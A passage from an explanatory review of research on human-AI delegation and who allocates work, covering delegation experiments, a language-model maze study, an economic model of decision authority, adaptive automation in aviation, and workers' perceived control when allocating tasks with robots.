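Feedback may work better when people also see how certain the AI is. *Enhancing AI Use*, a later experiment on delegation, showed people the AI's certainty before each decision to delegate, whether the AI had been right afterwards, or both. Either kind of information alone had no effect on the team's performance or made it worse. Both together led people to delegate more often and to choose better cases to delegate. One explanation is that a certainty score means little to people until they have seen how often the AI is right when it is certain.

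In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with information about the task. They asked 240 people to predict whether individual Americans earned more than $50,000 a year from their age, education, occupation and working hours. Before each of 12 predictions, participants chose whether to delegate it to an AI that was more accurate than they were. One group could look up how income varied with each attribute, such as the share of people in an occupation who earned more than $50,000. A second group could look up how accurate the AI was for people with each attribute. A third had both kinds of information, and a fourth had neither.

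Having both kinds of information raised the team's accuracy by 7.2 percentage points compared with having none. The income data alone raised it by 1.7 points and the AI's accuracy figures alone by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. The group that saw only the AI's accuracy delegated the most, about one case in 12 more than the group with no information, but gained little even though the AI was the better predictor. People with both kinds of information delegated slightly less than that group and chose their cases better. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the income data helped people judge their own chances while the accuracy figures helped them judge the AI's, the two quantities that the ideal rule compares. People with both kinds of information also reported a higher mental load than those with none.

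People can also do well when the AI's weaknesses are large. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), 23 people and 16 AI agents played 24 quiz games in which people could delegate questions to the agents or consider the agents' answers. The agents beat the human teams, but people and agents did better together than either did separately. The researchers chose questions that exploit known AI weaknesses, so good delegation could help more than it might in ordinary work.

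Image labelling and income prediction also leave little room for expertise. In *Decision-Making Dilemma in Human-Automation Interaction* (Cui, 2021), 881 people played a computer game in which the player decided which tasks to automate, an intelligent system decided, or the system advised and the player decided. The best arrangement depended on how uncertain the task was and how expert the player was, so we can't conclude that experts would delegate badly in their own field just because online workers did when labelling photographs.

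### How people respond when an AI chooses their cases

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) put into practice part of what the earlier experiment had assumed, by giving people only the cases that an AI had chosen for them. The task was again image labelling, with 16 possible labels and images distorted to make them harder. One part of the AI labelled the images. The other, trained on earlier human answers, predicted whether a person would label an image correctly. The AI delegated an image if the second part was more confident than the first, which is close to the ideal rule.

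The 196 participants each labelled 20 images in one of three groups:

- *Open delegation*: people received images that the AI had selected for humans and were told that the AI was deciding who labelled what. They also saw five images that it had kept for itself.
- *Hidden delegation*: people received images from the same selection but heard nothing about an AI.
- *No delegation*: people received images chosen at random from the whole test set.

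Accuracy was 84.5% with open delegation, 83.7% with hidden delegation and 67.1% with none. The AI would have been right on only 60% of the images it delegated. Across all images, the team reached 80.0%, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone. These figures imply that the AI delegated about one image in six, so the team's gain of about four points came from a large improvement on those images.

People in both delegation groups were also more satisfied, with average ratings of 3.65 and 3.62 out of 5, against 3.35 for people with random images. Their self-efficacy, or belief that they could do the task, was higher too, at 5.29 and 5.37 out of 7, against 4.63.

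Hiding the delegation made no detectable difference to accuracy, satisfaction or self-efficacy. The two delegation groups differed only in what they knew about who was choosing the images, so the gains came from the images selected and not from knowing that an AI chose them. People did better because the AI gave them images that people tend to get right, not because they became better at labelling. Awareness may still have a small effect, since a study with groups of about 65 people could have missed a true difference of around four percentage points in accuracy. People might also mind more if an AI took over routing their regular work than if it did so for ten minutes in an online study.

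In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) studied people who judged wildlife conservation cases that an AI had declined to decide. People were more accurate when they knew that the AI had deferred to them but did not see its prediction. Telling people that a case was too hard for the AI may encourage them to look more carefully, while showing them its guess may undo the benefit. It is less clear why knowing about the delegation helped here but not in the experiment by Hemmer and colleagues.

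Hemmer and colleagues also tested whether self-efficacy mediated the effects of delegation. In their statistical model, open delegation added about 3.4 correct answers out of 20, but only about half of one answer came through self-efficacy. The rest was a direct effect. By contrast, self-efficacy accounted for most of the increase in satisfaction, 0.29 out of 0.34 points.

These indirect effects are hard to interpret causally because the researchers measured self-efficacy after the task. People who have just labelled 20 relatively easy images have good reason to feel capable, even without seeing their scores, so doing well could have raised their self-efficacy rather than the reverse. One of the three satisfaction questions was also about people's satisfaction with their own performance, which overlaps with feeling capable. Self-efficacy could still be an alternative to perceived control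 and perceived fairness in explaining why people like some arrangements more than others.

Self-efficacy may instead lower accuracy when people do the routing. In the income study by Spitzer and colleagues, the team was less likely to get a case right if the person felt better suited to it, after adjusting for how suited they thought the AI was and how difficult they found the case. Confident people tend to keep their cases, including many that the AI would have gotten right. When the AI delegates, a person's confidence cannot affect which cases they get, so it is less likely to lower accuracy.

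### Language models that decide when to involve a person

The AI delegators described so far were image classifiers that followed a rule set by researchers. Language-model agents can decide for themselves whether to delegate. Li, Liu and colleagues tested whether such agents involve a person at the right moments in *Who Takes the Lead?* (October 2026).

An agent and a person each controlled a figure in a small maze, and the team won when either figure reached the exit. Only one figure could move per turn, and the agent decided which. It could move its own figure or delegate the turn to the person, with or without a recommended direction. The person could ignore the recommendation but could not claim a turn.

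The researchers varied who started closer to the exit. The shorter route was always five moves, and the other was either five or seven. The agent saw the whole maze, but nobody told it which route was shorter. Four of the researchers played the human role for 120 games each, 480 in total. The table shows how often each model involved the person in its first decision and how often it could solve a similar maze alone.

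| Model | Mazes solved alone | AI's route shorter | Routes equal | Human's route shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three capable models mostly followed the ideal rule without being told to. Command R, an older and much weaker model, involved the person more often overall, in about 42% of its first decisions versus about 28% for the others. But it did so less often when the person had the shorter route than when the routes were equal. A manager looking only at the overall rates might conclude that Command R was the most cooperative of the four.

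None of the models began a game by giving the turn away without a recommendation. This may be because, according to the agent's instructions, its teammate could see only a small area of the maze, so withholding a direction would have wasted information. That is a simpler explanation than reluctance to give up control. The instructions also never identified the teammate as human, so the choices are not evidence of how models treat people in particular.

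The maze is in one respect an easy test of delegation, because an agent that can read the map can work out exactly who is closer, whereas a person looking at a blurred photograph has to guess their own chance of being right. Command R may have failed simply because it could not read the map. Li and colleagues point out that their results can only describe these games, since they tested four models with four players, all of whom were authors. The experiment shows that current models can route well when the better choice can be computed, but not how well they would judge a colleague's expertise or whether people would be content to wait for an agent to give them a turn.

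### When authority changes how hard people work

The delegation rule treats each member's accuracy as fixed. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) presents a formal economic model in which accuracy varies, because people put in less effort when an AI makes the final decision.

In the model, an employer faces several courses of action and doesn't know what each is worth. One is best for the employer and another is best for the worker, as when a truck driver prefers a route that passes a friend's town. The employer's favourite is worth B to the employer and βb to the worker. The worker's favourite is worth αB to the employer and b to the worker. The numbers α and β lie between 0 and 1, and higher values mean the two sides' interests are closer. Doing nothing is worth zero to both, and choosing blindly is worse.

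The AI learns what the options are worth with probability E, at no extra cost, and picks the one the employer prefers. The worker learns this with probability e, which depends on their effort. The employer first gives one of them the authority to decide. The worker then chooses how hard to work, the one without authority reports what they found, and the one with authority makes the choice. If the one with authority found nothing, they follow the other's suggestion.

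The worker's reward for a little more effort depends on who has authority:

- If the AI decides, effort matters only when the AI finds nothing, so the reward is (1 − E)b.
- If the worker decides, effort lets them choose their own favourite instead of relying on the AI's suggestion, so the reward is (1 − Eβ)b.

Because β is at most 1, the worker has at least as much reason to make an effort when they have the authority as when the AI does. Athey and colleagues describe the danger of AI authority as people "falling asleep at the wheel". A better AI reduces effort whoever has the authority, because the worker can rely on it more.

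The employer must weigh this loss of effort against the AI's better choices. If E is at least as large as α, AI authority is always best. If E is below α, AI authority is best only if the worker would not work much harder with authority than without it. Specifically, (1 − E)/(1 − E/α) must be at least as large as the worker's effort under human authority divided by their effort under AI authority. Athey and colleagues invert this effort ratio in their worked case, which makes AI authority look best regardless of E. The invented example below therefore uses their payoff formulas directly, with B = 100, b = 1, α = 0.9, β = 0.5 and an effort cost of e²/2.

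| AI's chance of finding the best option | Worker's effort, human decides | Worker's effort, AI decides | Employer's payoff, human decides | Employer's payoff, AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no AI) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 90 | 90 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.70 | 81 | 74 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 81 | 74 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 90 | 91 |

In this example, an AI that finds the best option 60% of the time leaves the employer worse off than having no AI, and giving it authority increases the loss. The AI has to be very good before it makes up for the worker's reduced effort. This result depends on how much workers cut their effort as the AI improves. If they barely cut it, or if their interests differ greatly from the employer's, a better AI always helps.

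Athey and colleagues derive four kinds of AI that an employer might want. A "replacement" AI is so reliable that it should decide, and an "augmentation" AI supports a worker who keeps authority. An "unreliable" AI has authority, but the employer deliberately keeps it less capable than it could be so that workers stay alert. An "antagonistic" AI makes suggestions that the worker particularly dislikes, which motivates the worker to find a better option first. The model leaves out the fact that a real employer who tried this would probably lose some goodwill. It also leaves out any value that people place on having a say, since authority affects the worker only through the options chosen and the effort the worker makes.

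The model is theoretical, and none of the image-labelling experiments tested it, but they suggest that routing the case before the person starts work could reduce the problem. In the model, the worker must decide how hard to try before knowing whether the AI will find an answer. Someone who receives a delegated image knows that the AI will not answer it, so their effort counts in full. That may be why people in the open-delegation group did not slack off. The risk of slacking off is greater for someone who has to watch an AI work and take over only if it fails.

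## Who triggers a handover when the workload changes

During a single flight, pilots and automation may pass the same job back and forth several times. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes how pilots usually control both direction and altitude during takeoff, leave altitude to the automation during the climb, often hand over both while cruising, and may take one back for the descent. These handovers often happen while the pilot is busy with something else.

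In adaptable automation, the operator decides when to hand a task to the machine and when to take it back. In adaptive automation, the system detects a change, often in the operator's workload, and switches control itself. Designers can combine the two by having the system ask the operator for approval or allow a few seconds for a veto.

### One handover, step by step

Suppose a pilot is steering by hand when several radio calls arrive at once, and the autopilot could do the steering.

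Either the pilot or the system first has to detect that the workload has risen. An overloaded pilot has very little attention to spare for this and may ask for help too late. The system needs a trigger, and *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists critical events, the operator's performance, physiological signals, models of the operator's thinking, and combinations of these. Most of these are only indirect signs of workload, so they can cause unnecessary handovers. Researchers who train software to recognise workload also struggle to establish how high the workload actually was. *A Systematic Review of Ground Truth Labeling and Prediction for Cognitive Workload* found that about 28% of 75 recent studies relied on people's own ratings after the event.

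The trigger also affects how people feel about the switch, and a takeover straight after a mistake can feel like a reprimand. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) describes experiments in which people sometimes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety when their own poor performance triggered the switch than when an outside event triggered it or they made it themselves.

A pilot who presses the button already knows about the handover, but a system that starts one has to announce it, and the announcement competes for the pilot's attention with the radio calls that caused the overload. Asking the pilot for approval adds another decision. Giving the pilot a set time to veto the handover avoids this, but a busy pilot may not notice before the time runs out.

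After a handover, both sides need to agree on who has control. Even when they do, a person who acts quickly may leave an earlier setting unchanged. Inagaki gives the example of a Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots responded immediately to a ground-proximity warning but failed to retract the speed brake, which they had extended to descend. Inagaki argues that retracting the brake automatically could have prevented the crash, so leaving every part of an emergency manoeuvre to people is not always safer.

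Whoever receives the task has to catch up. For people, this means regaining situation awareness: knowing what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. A pilot who chooses when to resume steering can check the instruments first, but if the system decides when to return it, the pilot may still be thinking about the radio.

### When the workload rises and when it falls

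Ge, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the two schemes in *Effects of Human–Automation Authority Allocation on Multitasking Performance under Workload Conditions*, using a computer test that imitates the demands of a cockpit. According to Asia Research News' *Lingnan University joint study*, the participants were university students who tracked a target with a joystick, monitored a system and managed resources at the same time.

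The first experiment, with 23 people, checked that the researchers could raise the workload as intended. When they did, tracking accuracy fell from 76% to 55%, while performance on the other two tasks barely changed. The researchers think people under pressure prioritized the tasks that called for separate responses and neglected tracking, which needed continuous attention. Tracking was therefore the task people most needed help with.

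In the second experiment, 69 people worked under one of two arrangements while the workload rose and fell. Under *human-led authority*, the operator decided when to hand tasks to the system and when to take them back. Under *shared authority*, the system detected changes in workload and took over or returned certain tasks. The name is a little misleading, because the system initiated the handovers in both directions.

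Shared authority led to better performance when the workload rose from low to high, while human-led authority worked better when it fell from high to low. People with human-led authority also reported less fatigue. Asia Research News reports that this difference appeared in the later stages of the experiment, so a short trial might have missed it.

The researchers explain that a system can take over tracking before the operator is overwhelmed, but the operator then becomes detached from the task. When the system hands tracking back, the operator needs time to regain situation awareness, and performance drops. Ge and colleagues also report that shared authority led to conflict between the operator and the automation. They attribute the extra fatigue to the effort of monitoring the system, understanding its decisions and anticipating its next move.

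The account of what was happening in the operators' minds is an interpretation of the measured performance differences and fatigue ratings, and other explanations fit the same results. Operators with human-led authority may have left the automation on for longer after the busy period, in which case the automation would account for part of their better performance. They may also have been less tired because they used the automation more, or because they valued having a say.

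A handover can improve performance while the machine has the task but reduce it after the person takes the task back. As a rough calculation, the handover is worthwhile if G × T is greater than L × R, where G is the improvement, T is how long the machine has the task, L is the loss, and R is how long the person needs to recover.

Suppose automation could keep tracking accuracy at 76% when an overloaded person would manage only 55%, a gain of 21 percentage points. If the person's accuracy is then 30 points below usual for 14 seconds after taking over again (both figures are invented), the automation must have the task for more than 20 seconds to produce a net gain. A system that reacts promptly gives the automation more time on the task, and a person who chooses a good moment to resume may lose less accuracy afterwards. A system that switches with every small change in workload repeats that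 loss each time and gains little in between.

### Suggested and forced handovers

A US Army study separated detecting a change in workload from deciding how to respond, two steps that Ge and colleagues had kept together. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 Army aviators who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. The aviators took a version of the same multitasking test, with a fourth task in which they listened for their call sign and tuned a radio.

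The system estimated workload from a model of how much the current tasks interfered with each other. It did not measure the pilots themselves. When the estimate crossed an upper limit, the system chose a task to automate, and when the estimate fell below a lower limit, it chose one to return. Each pilot completed four ten-minute sessions, which combined two handover methods with two displays:

- With *voluntary* handover, a switch on the screen changed colour to suggest a change, and the pilot decided whether to make it.
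- With *forced* handover, the system made the change, and the pilot could neither refuse nor reverse it.
- The *transparent* display showed the estimated workload and the limits that triggered a suggestion or a switch.
- The *opaque* display left this panel out.

During each session, the researchers froze the simulation and asked questions to test the three parts of situation awareness. The table shows average scores, from 0 to 1 for the questions and out of 100 for the communications task and the workload rating.

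| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the current state | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Understanding the situation | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Anticipating what comes next | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Communications task | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Workload rating | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

Pilots understood the situation and did the communications task much better with voluntary handover (p < 0.001 for both), but they were slightly worse at noticing the current state. The handover method had no significant effect on their workload ratings.

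The gain in understanding may partly reflect memory, because one question was about which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and a pilot who flipped the switch is more likely to remember. The communications result is harder to dismiss because it measures how well the team did the work. A forced switch might have interrupted pilots while they were tuning the radio, or pilots with a choice might have automated the radio when it suited them.

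Vogl and colleagues also conclude, mainly from eye tracking, that voluntary handover increases trust, but the pilots' questionnaire ratings of trust did not change significantly. For example, pilots spent less of their viewing time on the automated fuel-management task when they had controlled the handover (12% and 14%) than when it was forced (18% and 33%). They may have trusted the automation more, or they may have had less need to check it because they had turned it on themselves.

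The findings about the display are unreliable. Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays because they concluded that transparent ones made multitasking less efficient and events harder to anticipate. But their own averages were better with the transparent display on both measures. The efficiency scores were 0.76 and 0.83 with the transparent display, against 0.62 and 0.64 with the opaque one. The researchers had reversed the sign of this score for their analysis, which might explain the mistake, but they did not reverse the anticipation scores. The transparent display also let pilots partly adjust how the system made decisions, so it gave them more authority as well as more information.

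A system can detect that a pilot needs help and still let the pilot decide whether to hand over, apparently without making the work feel harder. Vogl and colleagues recommend this as the default and would keep forced takeovers for emergencies such as an imminent collision. But the forced takeovers they tested were unusually strict because pilots could not override them, so the study cannot show how a system that switches first and accepts corrections would compare.

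### When the system's timing works better

Some experiments favour letting the system make the switch. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues had people do a monitoring task and a resource-management task while a tracking task switched between automatic and manual control. Brain signals triggered the switch in one experiment, and participants controlled it themselves in the other. Participants who controlled the switch reported a higher workload and were less aware of the instrument settings. Because each system was tested in a separate experiment, some of the difference could come from the participants or the conditions.

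This result seems to conflict with the lower fatigue that Ge and colleagues found under human-led authority, but workload and fatigue are different measures. Deciding when to switch may take effort in the moment but be less tiring over a long session than working with a system that switches unpredictably. Testing this would require an experiment that measures workload and fatigue over several hours.

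People may also find a system's behaviour easier to accept if they can predict it. In *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025), 27 people assembled gearboxes with a robot. For one group, the robot changed its speed according to how close the person was. A second group set the speed with buttons, and a third worked with a robot at a fixed speed. The robot's part of the cycle took an average of 320 seconds when the robot set the speed, 381 when workers set it and 446 when it was fixed.

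The fixed robot could not speed up at all, so the times are not a fair test of authority, and the ratings are more informative. Workers who set the robot's speed found the task more demanding than those with the fixed robot, although demands were low in every group and fell with practice. Workers whose robot set its own speed felt more absorbed than the fixed-speed group. They could learn the simple rule that the robot's speed depended on how close they were, and could influence it just by moving. However, the experiment included no handovers, so nobody had to regain awareness of work that the robot had been doing.

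### An average that cannot settle the question

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, which should help when individual studies disagree. Johnson's meta-analysis of 35 studies reported that adaptive automation improved performance by 0.35 standard deviations and reduced workload by 0.50. Gains of this size would be useful, but there are good reasons not to rely on these estimates.

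Johnson does not list the 35 studies, and the paper's reference list has only 22 entries, several of them books or theoretical articles. In the method section, Johnson promises statistics on how much the studies differed, but the results include neither these nor the number of studies behind each average. The confidence intervals for performance, workload and safety all extend exactly 0.25 on either side of the estimate, which would be a strange coincidence for three outcomes measured in different sets of studies.

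Johnson counted a system as adaptive whether the machine or the user changed the level of automation, and compared adaptive systems with manual work or fixed automation. Even if the averages were sound, they would show only whether it helps to change the level during a task, not who should decide when to change it.

### The system switches and the operator can override

In a hybrid scheme, the system triggers handovers by default, but the operator can reverse them. In *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation*, Li, Sarter and colleagues (2013) tested a hybrid scheme with operators controlling a simulated robotic arm. They compared it with fixed automation, switching by the system alone and switching by the operator alone. The hybrid scheme improved performance and reduced workload in routine scenarios, and operators preferred it to fixed automation and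 to switching by the system alone.

However, the researchers concluded that these benefits came mainly from "excessive use of high levels of automation" under the hybrid. Because the machine was doing more of the work, the gains are weak evidence that dividing authority itself helped. Heavy automation also performs best in routine scenarios. Johnson cites earlier research in which higher levels of automation improved routine performance and reduced workload but made people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering from failures. A hybrid that encourages people to leave the automation on could have the same drawbacks.

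The results from Ge and colleagues suggest a more specific hybrid, in which the system can take over a task when the workload rises but the operator decides when to take it back. Operators would get help when they are too busy to ask for it, and time to prepare before resuming the task. However, they might put off resuming, which would again lead to heavy use of automation. A fair test would therefore have to include automation failures and record how long the machine handled each task.

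An override can also start a conflict over control. In the system described in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019), both the operator and the software could switch a robot between levels of autonomy. The design depended on the operator accepting the software's switches, and on whoever received control being able to correct the drop in performance that had triggered the switch. When either condition failed, the two could repeatedly override each other, even when the override was a mistake. Operators mostly overrode the software in these cases because its switches felt intrusive and aggressive, and they did not want to give up control. A hybrid therefore needs a rule for whose decision stands and for how long, because the right to override is not enough if the software can immediately switch back.

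## Perceived control: what people gain from having a say

The operators who kept overriding their robot's software did so partly because they did not want to give up control. They may have expected to make better decisions than the software, or valued control for its own sake. Anyone deciding who should allocate the work needs to know which motive is stronger, because better software may win over workers who mainly want good decisions but does little for those who want a say.

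### Why control might matter at work

In the 1970s, Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham developed the job characteristics model, a theory of what makes work motivating. It describes a job by five characteristics: how many skills it uses, how much it matters to other people, how much feedback it provides, how much autonomy it allows, and its task identity, meaning whether the worker completes a whole piece of work or only a fragment. Hackman and Oldham argued that autonomy makes people feel responsible for the results of their work, which motivates them to do it well. They combined the five ratings into one score:

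motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

Because the formula multiplies by autonomy, a loss of control can outweigh a job's other good features. Suppose a warehouse job rates 4 out of 7 on every characteristic, which gives a score of 64. If a scheduling program takes over the planning and the autonomy rating falls to 2, the score falls to 32, even though the physical work is the same.

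In *Psychological Effects of the Allocation Process in Human–Robot Interaction*, Tausch, Kluge and Adolph (2020) applied this thinking to robots. They argued that workers lose some freedom when they share tasks with a robot, and that influence over how the tasks are divided could give some of it back. They also expected that allocating tasks would affect people's mental effort.

Evidence from ordinary workplaces fits the theory. *Perceived Control by Employees* (Spector, 1986) combined studies of autonomy and of participation in decisions. Employees who felt more in control were more satisfied, committed and motivated, and they performed better. They also had fewer physical symptoms and less emotional distress, and were less likely to leave their jobs. The results were similar for autonomy and participation, except that the only study of participation and absenteeism found no link between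 them.

These associations don't show what causes what. Managers may give more freedom to people who already perform well, and people who like their job may notice its freedoms more. Researchers can learn more by changing the work itself, as Bond and Bunce (2001) did in *Job control mediates change in a work reorganization intervention for stress reduction*. They concluded that greater job control accounted for the improvement.

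In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) tested whether people value control for its own sake, apart from the money it can earn. Participants could keep the right to make a decision or pass it to someone else, and they stated the least favourable terms on which they would pass it on. At those terms, keeping the right and giving it up were equally attractive. Each option was also a gamble with known payoffs, so the researchers later offered the same gambles without the decision right and measured how much each was worth to the participant.

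Suppose someone is indifferent between keeping a decision and giving it up, but later values the gamble they get by keeping it at $10 and the gamble they get by giving it up at $12 (invented figures). They needed an extra $2 to give up the right to decide, so that right was worth $2 to them. Someone who cared only about the payoffs would be indifferent only if they valued both gambles equally.

A large majority of participants valued the right to decide for its own sake. Bartling and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why organisations find it so hard to reallocate decision rights. A company that gives planning to a program may therefore make its workers worse off even if the program plans perfectly. However, the experiment did not involve losing control to a machine, and people might value the right to allocate boxes less than the right to make a financial decision.

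### Imagining a job with a robot

Tausch and Kluge (2020) tested whether people would be more satisfied with a human-robot team if they allocated its tasks themselves. They ran an online experiment in German with 151 people, including 81 students and 52 employees. Participants imagined making lollipops with a robot in a sweet factory. The job had eight steps, from fetching the sticks to wrapping the lollipops, and the robot could do all of them except pressing a fizzy sugar ball into each mould.

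The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. The robot allocated the tasks in the first group, and management did in the second. Both groups received the same allocation, with four steps for the person and four for the robot. People in the third group chose which steps to do. Everyone then rated the arrangement, learned that the day's output was 10,000 lollipops, and rated their satisfaction with that result. Nothing indicated whether 10,000 was a good number.

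The table shows how much higher the average ratings were among people who allocated the tasks themselves.

| Rating | Compared with robot allocation | Compared with management allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | +1.34 | +1.47 |
| Task identity | +1.19 | +1.04 |
| Satisfaction with how the decision was made | +0.93 | +1.06 |
| Satisfaction with the resulting allocation | +1.08 | +1.13 |
| Satisfaction with the day's output | +0.60 | +0.82 |

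All of these differences were statistically significant. People who allocated the tasks rated their autonomy much higher, at 2.93 on average compared with about 1.5 for the others. The gap in satisfaction with the output was smaller but more surprising, because people with a say were happier with the same number of lollipops. Tausch and Kluge suggest that these people felt they had come closer to achieving their own goals.

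Among the 50 people who chose for themselves, the choice of tasks had no detectable effect on satisfaction. They gave themselves an average of about three and a half steps, including the one the robot could not do, and produced 37 different allocations. This suggests that their greater satisfaction came more from choosing than from getting better tasks. But nobody had to carry out the tasks, so which ones they got may not have mattered much to them.

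Tausch and Kluge also examined whether autonomy explained the higher satisfaction with the decision process. In their model, the indirect effect through autonomy was 0.20 and the remaining direct effect was 0.34, so autonomy accounted for about 37% of the total effect. These figures do not establish that autonomy caused the satisfaction, because participants rated both in the same questionnaire.

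Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the people whose tasks the robot allocated and those whose tasks management allocated. However, about 40% of the robot group said that the company had made the decision. Tausch and Kluge kept these people in the analysis because a company decides what its robots do, but including them makes the result weak evidence that workers don't care whether a machine or a manager gives the orders.

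Among people with no say, satisfaction with the process depended on how much they trusted whoever decided and whether they thought the decision used appropriate criteria. Together, these two ratings accounted for 48% of the variation in satisfaction. If a company cannot let workers allocate tasks, explaining its decisions may still make them more acceptable.

### Real work with a robot

Participants in the lollipop experiment did no work. Tausch, Peifer and colleagues (2022), in *Human–robot interaction*, followed it with a laboratory experiment in which 87 people made goods with a real robot. In one condition, a computer program called a support system allocated the tasks. In another, the program proposed an allocation that the participant could revise. In the third, the participant allocated all the tasks. The second condition resembled what some MIT participants had suggested, a machine-made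 plan that a person could override.

People who allocated the tasks themselves reported more autonomy and process control, but also more mental effort. Those with no influence seemed less satisfied with the process. Participants preferred to allocate the tasks themselves or to be able to adapt the allocation. *Task Allocation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Tausch, 2021), a dissertation that covers both experiments, describes the effects on autonomy, process control, mental effort and satisfaction as medium to large.

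When the support system took part in the allocation, people who trusted it more were more satisfied. Trust was a moderator, meaning that it changed how much the system's involvement affected satisfaction. A worker who trusts the system may therefore lose little satisfaction by letting it plan, while a colleague who distrusts it may resent the same plan. An employer who looked only at average satisfaction would miss this difference.

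People can have more control without more effort. In an experiment in *The effect of human autonomy and robot work pace on perceived workload* (2023), people did an assembly task, placing tiles with a robot. Letting the person start each sequence and choose the order of the tiles, instead of leaving both to the robot, reduced five measures of perceived workload. The researchers refer to Robert Karasek's job demand-control model, in which demanding work causes less strain if people can control how they do it. Deciding when to start takes almost no thought and lets someone rest briefly, whereas writing a plan for the whole team is itself demanding.

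Control over timing may be the most useful kind to offer when the work leaves little else to decide. *Job control within semi-automated production tasks* (Rosen, 2023) found that standardised assembly tasks benefited most from control over timing. In many factories, safety or quality rules fix both the method and the parts, but a robot can often wait until the worker is ready.

### Factory workers allocating their own tasks

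Schmidbauer, Zafari and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Workers' Preferences in Human–Robot Task Assignment*, studied 25 employees of an Austrian electronics manufacturer, most of them production workers. Each participant worked with a robotic arm to assemble and test a device. Either the person or the robot could do 13 of the job's 18 tasks, which allowed 8,192 different allocations.

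Every participant tried two arrangements. In "adaptive task sharing", they assigned each of the 13 tasks to themselves or the robot by dragging it on a screen. Despite the name, the system adapted nothing on its own. In the "leftover" arrangement, the researchers had already given the robot every task it could reasonably do, which left the participant with four.

Of the 25 participants, 18 preferred to allocate the tasks themselves. If workers had no preference overall, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Participants also felt more in control, more competent and more satisfied with the allocation when they made it themselves. Most said that if their team got a robot, a person involved in production should allocate the tasks. One explained that they had long experience of the work and knew the "requirements and challenges of each component."

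Participants were no more satisfied with how the work went or with its result, though, and they rated their collaboration with the robot as better in the leftover arrangement. Overall workload did not differ significantly, but the work was more physically demanding when people chose their own tasks, presumably because they gave themselves more to do.

Schmidbauer and colleagues suggest that mistakes and the robot's slow movements may have worsened people's impression of the result. Participants made five mistakes that needed correcting when they allocated the tasks themselves and one when they did not. The difference could be due to chance, since there were so few mistakes, or to people doing more tasks by hand when they chose the allocation.

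The difference in workload also makes the preference harder to interpret. One arrangement gave people authority and as much of the job as they wanted, while the other gave them neither. Someone who disliked watching a robot do 14 tasks might have been just as happy with half the work assigned by a manager. Participants tended to keep the checking tasks, such as comparing a circuit board with the order list, and give the robot the lifting and placing, so they may have wanted a more interesting job as much as authority. To separate the two, researchers could give some workers an allocation that another worker had chosen. If they were less satisfied than the workers who had chosen the same tasks, authority would be the more likely reason.

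### Why the MIT participants preferred the robot's plan

Participants in the MIT experiment preferred the robot to allocate all the tasks, while people in the later experiments mostly favoured having a say. Schmidbauer and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the participants, arguing that students can only imagine a factory job in the abstract, while their own participants had a real interest in how their workplace would change. This may be part of the explanation, but more than half of the people in the lollipop experiment were also students, and they were more satisfied when they allocated the tasks.

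The experiments also differed in what it cost participants to have a say.

| | Gombolay and colleagues | Tausch and Kluge | Schmidbauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Real assembly | Imagined | Real assembly |
| How people allocated tasks | Wrote a plan for 16 subtasks and three team members | Picked from seven steps | Dragged 13 tasks on a screen |
| Stated goal | Finish as fast as possible | None | No target for time or quality |
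| Effect on output | The robot's plan was faster | None, by design | Not a measure in the comparison |
| Who people favoured | The robot | Themselves | Themselves |

Workers should want to allocate the tasks if having a say matters more to them than the effort of planning plus any loss to the team from using their plan. In the MIT experiment, both the effort and the loss were large, since planning took about five minutes and the team then worked more slowly. In the lollipop experiment, choosing took moments and could not reduce the output. People could therefore value control equally in both experiments and still make opposite choices.

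The tile experiment supports this explanation. Its researchers point out that in the studies that favour automation, the robot's active role had clear performance advantages, such as faster work or less rescheduling. But effort alone does not seem to stop people wanting a say. Participants in the laboratory study by Tausch and colleagues reported more mental effort when they allocated the tasks, and they still wanted influence over the allocation.

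The MIT participants also got a rather unappealing kind of control. They had to do the hard part of the planning, but the robot set the order of the work in every arrangement, so they did not get the control over timing that seems to make work easier.

The findings may conflict partly because the researchers asked different questions, and a person can feel more in control and still have a worse opinion of the team. Gombolay and colleagues asked people about the robot, the team, and whether they would work with the robot again. Tausch and Kluge asked about autonomy and satisfaction with the decision. In the Austrian factory, the same people preferred to allocate the tasks themselves but thought the collaboration went better when they did not.

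Researchers could separate the effect of authority from the effects of planning effort and speed by offering equally fast, ready-made plans and letting either the worker or the program make the final choice. If workers still preferred to choose, neither the team's speed nor relief from planning could explain that preference.

### Giving up control for better results

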